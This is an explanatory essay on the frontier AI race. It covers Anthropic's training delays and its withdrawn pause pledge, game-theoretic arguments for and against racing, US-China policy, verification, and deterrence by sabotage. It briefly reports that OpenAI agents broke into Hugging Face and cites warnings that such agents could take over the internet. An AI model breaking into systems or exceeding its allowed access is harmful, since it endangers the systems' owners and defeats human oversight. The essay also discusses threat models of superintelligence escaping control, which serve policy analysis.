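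It is hard to tell how much influence Coxon's criticism had. The following weekend, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress. But he gave two other reasons for his change of mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the internet. Altman agreed with him, but said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and that Coxon had been criticizing the industry rather than Anthropic. But Coxon had named both of his former employers and written, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

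Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Only admitting evaluators required anyone to give something up immediately, and the US and Chinese governments were unenthusiastic.

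Anthropic had made a bigger sacrifice earlier in the year. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a scathing techtrenches.dev blog post about the company, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. The delay did not take the company out of the race.

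On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its systems. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

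### How much time the delays bought

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, measured the delay differently. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in reaching dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

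| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | — |
| Every new model waits 14 days before helping with research | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Every new model waits 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

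Starting the training run late achieves so little because research continues in the meantime, and the run can then use better methods. A waiting period achieves more because it repeats with each new model, and a model that starts helping later also produces its successor later. Even so, the 126 days gained are only about a third of the extra year that Amodei hoped for. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, that period would have to be almost six months for each new model to gain a full year.

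These estimates all come from one model of AI progress and have wide uncertainty. They also measure only lost time, and fixing security flaws and moving staff to alignment could make AI safer without delaying it. But the estimates cast doubt on Amodei's claim of a large sacrifice, because if research barely slowed, Anthropic probably gave up little of its lead.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Even one of the most worried groups therefore accepts a version of the argument for racing as a fallback.

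Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether Anthropic keeps going because it fears rivals or would build superintelligence even without a race.

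Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than it sounds. Hubinger says that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but the promise lets it continue as long as it believes a solution might exist. A safer rule would require the company to have a plan before building superintelligence.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

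In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with one that no longer obliged it to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and that it could not meet some of the strictest requirements without the rest of the industry.

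In rewriting its promise, Anthropic adopted as company policy the fourth step of the argument for racing, that one's own restraint barely lowers the total risk. Its reasoning may have been correct about a lone pause. But a promise made in advance is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult, and rivals who watched Anthropic rewrite this one have less reason to rely on the next. That loss of trust matters most if the race is a stag hunt.

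techtrenches.dev recalls that in June Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this a pledge that the company would never have to keep. The November delay did not depend on rivals, so Anthropic had moved some way back toward acting alone. Unlike the policy of 2023, though, the delay ends whenever Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

Before the pledge was gone, others had already complained that Amodei's remedies did not match his fears. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that extremely powerful AI might be one or two years away and recommended starting with transparency laws. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls that approach dangerously naive given his own timeline, because governments move slowly. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead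 regardless.

### What makes it hard to stop

If one company pauses, a rival a few months behind can overtake it, and the companies may not legally be able to agree to pause together. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, does not want a slowdown. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said one would not happen.

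Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy. It listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. As a public benefit corporation, it may weigh its mission against profit, but shareholders can still sell their shares. It had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

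Investors' reactions so far are mixed. Business Today reports that many sold AI shares after the leaders called for a slowdown in September. On 30 November, when Anthropic announced its delay, its shares closed up 15.9%. They might have risen anyway, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Perhaps investors will tolerate a short delay by a company whose current products are selling well, but would dislike slower growth across the industry. Anthropic did keep releasing new models, in September and again ten days before the listing.

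The companies that supply the computing power have made the largest financial commitments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have all committed very large sums to building or leasing data centers in the coming years.

Most of the money in these commitments is still unspent, so they are not strictly sunk costs. But a company that has signed a lease must pay rent or a penalty whether or not it trains another model, so stopping now saves it less than never signing would have. The commitments are a greater obstacle to a complete halt than to a slower pace, because data centers can still earn money by running existing models for customers during a pause in training stronger ones. A pause would most hurt companies that had borrowed or built expecting each new model to bring in far more revenue than the last.

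Slowing releases might also not slow the race, because the most important user of a new model may be the company that built it. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic is also holding some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improve.

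Keeping such an AI model inside the company protects the public from misuse. But the company can still use it to build its successor, and secrecy hides how far ahead the company is, which makes a mutual pause harder to keep in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses the use of a model to build its successor, but only temporarily, and the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety research.

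### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Some critics think the fear is mainly good for business. Calling a product powerful enough to end the world also advertises it, and strict rules may suit large firms that can afford to comply. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has attacked Amodei's proposals for regulation. Supporters of faster AI development described Coxon's resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win rules that favor the biggest companies. Lennard (2026) criticizes the warnings from the other side, arguing in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives grow extremely rich.

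Coxon does not fit this theory well. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and those who helped to spread his message had worried about AI for years. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, which weakened his own case. He feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, colleagues at Anthropic spoke among themselves of "crunch time" for humanity, which is hard to explain as advertising. Altman was writing about the danger before he had an AI company to promote.

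The executives' more recent announcements deserve more suspicion because the executives have more to gain from them. A techtrenches.dev post found that Anthropic's prospectus listed the training delay as a risk to investors on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure. According to the post, something probably was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. But nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and outsiders may not know when training begins.

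A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so the leaders' motives may matter less than whether anyone can check what they do. Lennard's complaint about neglected harms would hold even if every executive were honest, and it doesn't show that the larger danger is imaginary. Embedded evaluators could confirm when a company had stopped and whether it kept to its waiting period. Anthropic has begun working with some, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets from one another.

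## Whether the United States and China are in such a race over AI

American AI companies that say they cannot stop often cite competition from China as well as from each other. The American and Chinese governments could slow their companies down, so it matters whether they accept the argument for racing. Their statements show which steps of the argument each accepts, though neither has publicly said that it expects a catastrophe and means to race anyway.

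### What the two governments say

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the next day he called the warnings a hoax and said robots would not take over the world. When a reporter asked whether he was minimizing the risks, he denied it and said AI would do far more good than harm. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) adds that he thought winning would help address the risks.

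Trump therefore accepts that winning would be decisive, but he publicly discounts the danger. A leader who really believes that catastrophe won't happen can rationally race, because he sees no added risk worth weighing. Evidence of danger might persuade such a leader to stop, but proof that China would also stop would not, because he would expect a joint pause only to delay the benefits. Trump's private view may differ from his public one, though, since he was defending data centers and his record on AI before the midterm elections.

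Vice President JD Vance has come closer to knowingly accepting the danger. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, Vance said he did not know whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said that China might not pause too, and that Americans might then end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Reliable evidence that China had stopped would matter a great deal to someone who reasons this way. In a later radio interview, reported in Blaze Media's *‘Full pedal to the metal’*, he said that keeping American dominance in AI would be critical in the coming years.

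Others in Washington hold views between these positions. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, wants some safety measures but warned that rushed regulation would cause the United States to lose the race to China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, favors modest, voluntary safeguards and proposed that the two countries notify each other about AI problems.

When President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he said that AI must always remain under human control and that competition should stay within bounds, like runners catching up with one another rather than wrestlers. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) cites an American official who thought his remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether governments could contain the technology. Before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted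 to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

Xi's words are weak evidence of what China would do. A country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down, and Xi did not say what China would give up. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators had also said that Washington wanted the planned talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Still, Xi asked for AI to stay under control and Trump declined to negotiate limits, so the summit gave Trump no evidence that China would refuse them.

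The governments did agree to smaller steps. In May they decided to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026), and after the September summit they announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the channel as useful but no breakthrough. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump uses that term for AI in general, so his use of it doesn't show that he is pursuing machines far more capable than people.

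### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons, that China was still a serious contender, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said it was imperative for the United States and its allies to win the race.

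Aschenbrenner also thought that winning would make AI safer. He argued that a country well ahead of its rival could use part of its lead to pause at the most dangerous moment and work on alignment, then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Amodei's September 2026 proposal kept part of this idea. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, he wanted tighter chip export controls and better protection against theft so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

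This is a better argument for racing than simply wanting to win, but it works only if the leader uses the lead to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The paper also questions whether China would stand by while the United States won the race, and whether Washington could then force its terms on Beijing without unacceptable consequences.

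The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because each country is unsure what the other can do, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. But racers have strong reasons to keep their work secret, so a faster race would probably not be open. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that rivalry is already leading companies to neglect safety and security.

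### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept two of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. They reason that if China expected an American project to leave it defenseless soon, it would have a reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or with conventional strikes on data centers and chip factories.

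They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not understand what was at stake, which would contradict the second assumption. The United States might hide the project, which is unlikely given how much computing power the project would need. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

A country is more tempted to attack if it believes defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe. Suppose China values peace without an American superintelligence at 0, defeat at −60 and nuclear war at −100. Suppose also that the United States is certain to win unless China launches a limited strike, which would prevent an American victory. The strike then has a higher expected value than waiting if its chance of leading to nuclear war is below 60%. If China values defeat at only −20, the limit falls to 20%.

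Katzke and Futerman identify two further dangers that would exist even if nobody attacked. The first is that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could escape control and threaten the country that built it. Such a system would be decisive only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, and very fast improvement leaves the least time to make it safe. The second danger is that, if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain power at home, probably too much for American democracy to survive.

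A country would have to avoid all three dangers to benefit from winning. Even with an 80% chance of avoiding each one, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding all three. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows why finishing first is worth less than racers assume.

The danger of attack is the most doubtful of the three. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders who don't take the technology seriously are less likely to start a war over it, but this protection would weaken if one side's AI began to improve itself very quickly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

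### Whether the winner could dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether leading the race would give a country a decisive advantage. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a wide lead to dominate its rival.

Such a gap may be hard to open. A follower can train its models on the outputs of the leader's, a method called distillation, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that people generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI that rapidly improved itself might widen the gap before anyone could steal it, but it would also be harder to control.

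They show how their objections change the game in stages. Higher numbers are better for the country choosing, though they caution that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

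The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and is better if the rival races. On these numbers, a country with even a slight doubt about its rival should race.

Their case also requires racing alone to have a lower payoff than mutual restraint. Their own argument about danger supports this, because the payoff should be lower if racing alone also raises the risk of catastrophe. Lowering it from 3 to 2 produces a stag hunt, in which a country does better by holding back if it is more than 50% sure its rival will do the same.

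In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that even a wide lead in AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. He points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. To remove that protection from China, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of China's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defense against them.

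A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, which would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Missile defenses would not stop bombs delivered by underwater drone or already smuggled into cities.

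Fearon grants that an AI able to control people's minds might overcome all of this. But he thinks racing for it would make little sense, because no one, including one's own government, could be trusted with that much power.

If Fearon is right, coming second would be much less bad than racers fear. It might mean losing influence, markets or a fight over disputed territory, but not national independence. He accepts, for example, that better targeting could help China attack Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think he dismisses superintelligence too easily, because a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a groundless fear of a first strike could still cause a war.

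Fearon takes no position on whether AI might itself become a threat. If it might, his argument strengthens the case for restraint, because it implies that winning the race is worth less and gives no reason to think the technology is safer.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China is competing in AI, but Rendall and colleagues conclude that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find little sign of such a goal in China's public statements or behavior, and little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers published many leading models openly.

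Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that Americans have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government treats their success as a matter of national survival. Their interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false. Public evidence also can't rule out secret Chinese plans.

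The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

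The estimate covers only one site in each country, and it shows China's capabilities but not its intentions. It may also exaggerate the gap between the two countries' AI, partly because Chinese companies have been renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. The American site has about 14 times the capacity of the Chinese one, but Amodei estimates that the American lead in AI is usually a matter of months.

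The United States is now trying to stop this. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that month that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely.

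American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington had repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States was not fully committed to a race either. The November rule, which took effect after they wrote, suggests a stronger commitment.

If China lacks the chips to overtake the United States soon, the United States can probably slow down a little without losing its lead. But it could lose that opportunity if it uses the lead to justify racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing persuades a rival that it must race too. According to Asia Times, the consensus in China is that more restrictions will only push its companies toward self-sufficiency. The chip rule may therefore give the United States more time now but make China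 a more determined and independent rival later. That could be worthwhile if Washington used the time for safety, but Trump has said he wants to use it to stay ahead.

During the Second World War, the Americans raced to build the atomic bomb before Germany, which had given up on it. Rendall and colleagues warn of a different mistake with China, which is capable of racing to superintelligence and may start if American behavior convinces it that a race has begun.

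### Checking what a rival is doing

Verification, or checking whether a country is keeping to an agreement, would let each side hold back on condition that the other did. That would weaken the first step of the argument for racing, that a rival will go ahead whatever one does. Verification would most help a leader who reasons as Vance did in 2025, and would do little for one who thinks there is nothing to fear.

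Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions in which verification has worked before. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, disagree. They argue that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need to see too many of a country's economic and military secrets.

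Vaynman and Volpe's description fits today's industry better, because the companies that might build superintelligence also sell AI to the public. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military systems recognizable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. This could reduce the fear of a surprise attack, but it would not prevent a loss of control, which could also happen with a civilian system.

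An agreement could instead limit how powerful any system may become, whatever its purpose. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms would eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make such a limit harder to check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, besides detecting violations, countries need a way to make cheating unprofitable, and that few people have proposed a concrete one beyond severe economic sanctions.

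### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring a race without relying on trust. They worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War preferred death to communism. Under their plan, called mutual assured AI malfunction, any country that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project. Those rivals would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort.

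The plan targets the second step, that whoever finishes first gains a decisive advantage. It makes the prize impossible to win, though the prize remains as large as before. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, preventive attacks are a danger of racing, but under the plan they become a way to stop the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the plan deserves study, particularly as an emergency measure, but doubt that it would last. Destroying data centers does not stop people from developing better algorithms and chips, and in time a dangerous project might not need a large data center. Leading projects may also become much harder to hack. A rival could then stop them only with missiles, and might hit an ordinary data center that it had mistaken for a secret project.

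The threat also works as a deterrent only if both sides understand it. A government that saw its AI as an ordinary commercial product might cross a line it didn't know existed. Deterrence would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but each country would also have a reason to train its most capable systems to fight the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether the risk of nuclear war would be greater under deterrence or in an open race.

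### Agreeing on the danger

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

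Burnham's principle is close to what Xi said at the White House, so China might find it easy to sign, and signing would therefore show little. The independent checks would have to cover the most advanced projects for the compact to weaken the belief that a rival will go ahead regardless, and Trump has already refused to negotiate limits.

An agreement to disclose incidents may be easier to reach and could matter more at first. The argument for racing assumes that leaders believe catastrophe is a real possibility, which Trump publicly rejects. If governments had to report cases like the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, leaders would find it harder to dismiss the danger as a hoax or assume that it existed only in a rival's laboratories. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could serve a similar purpose, though Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies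 told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how seriously each government took it.

Either country could also share its safety research without waiting for an agreement. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing ways to prevent that would make the rival's project less dangerous even if the race continued, as long as the research did not also help the rival build more powerful AI.
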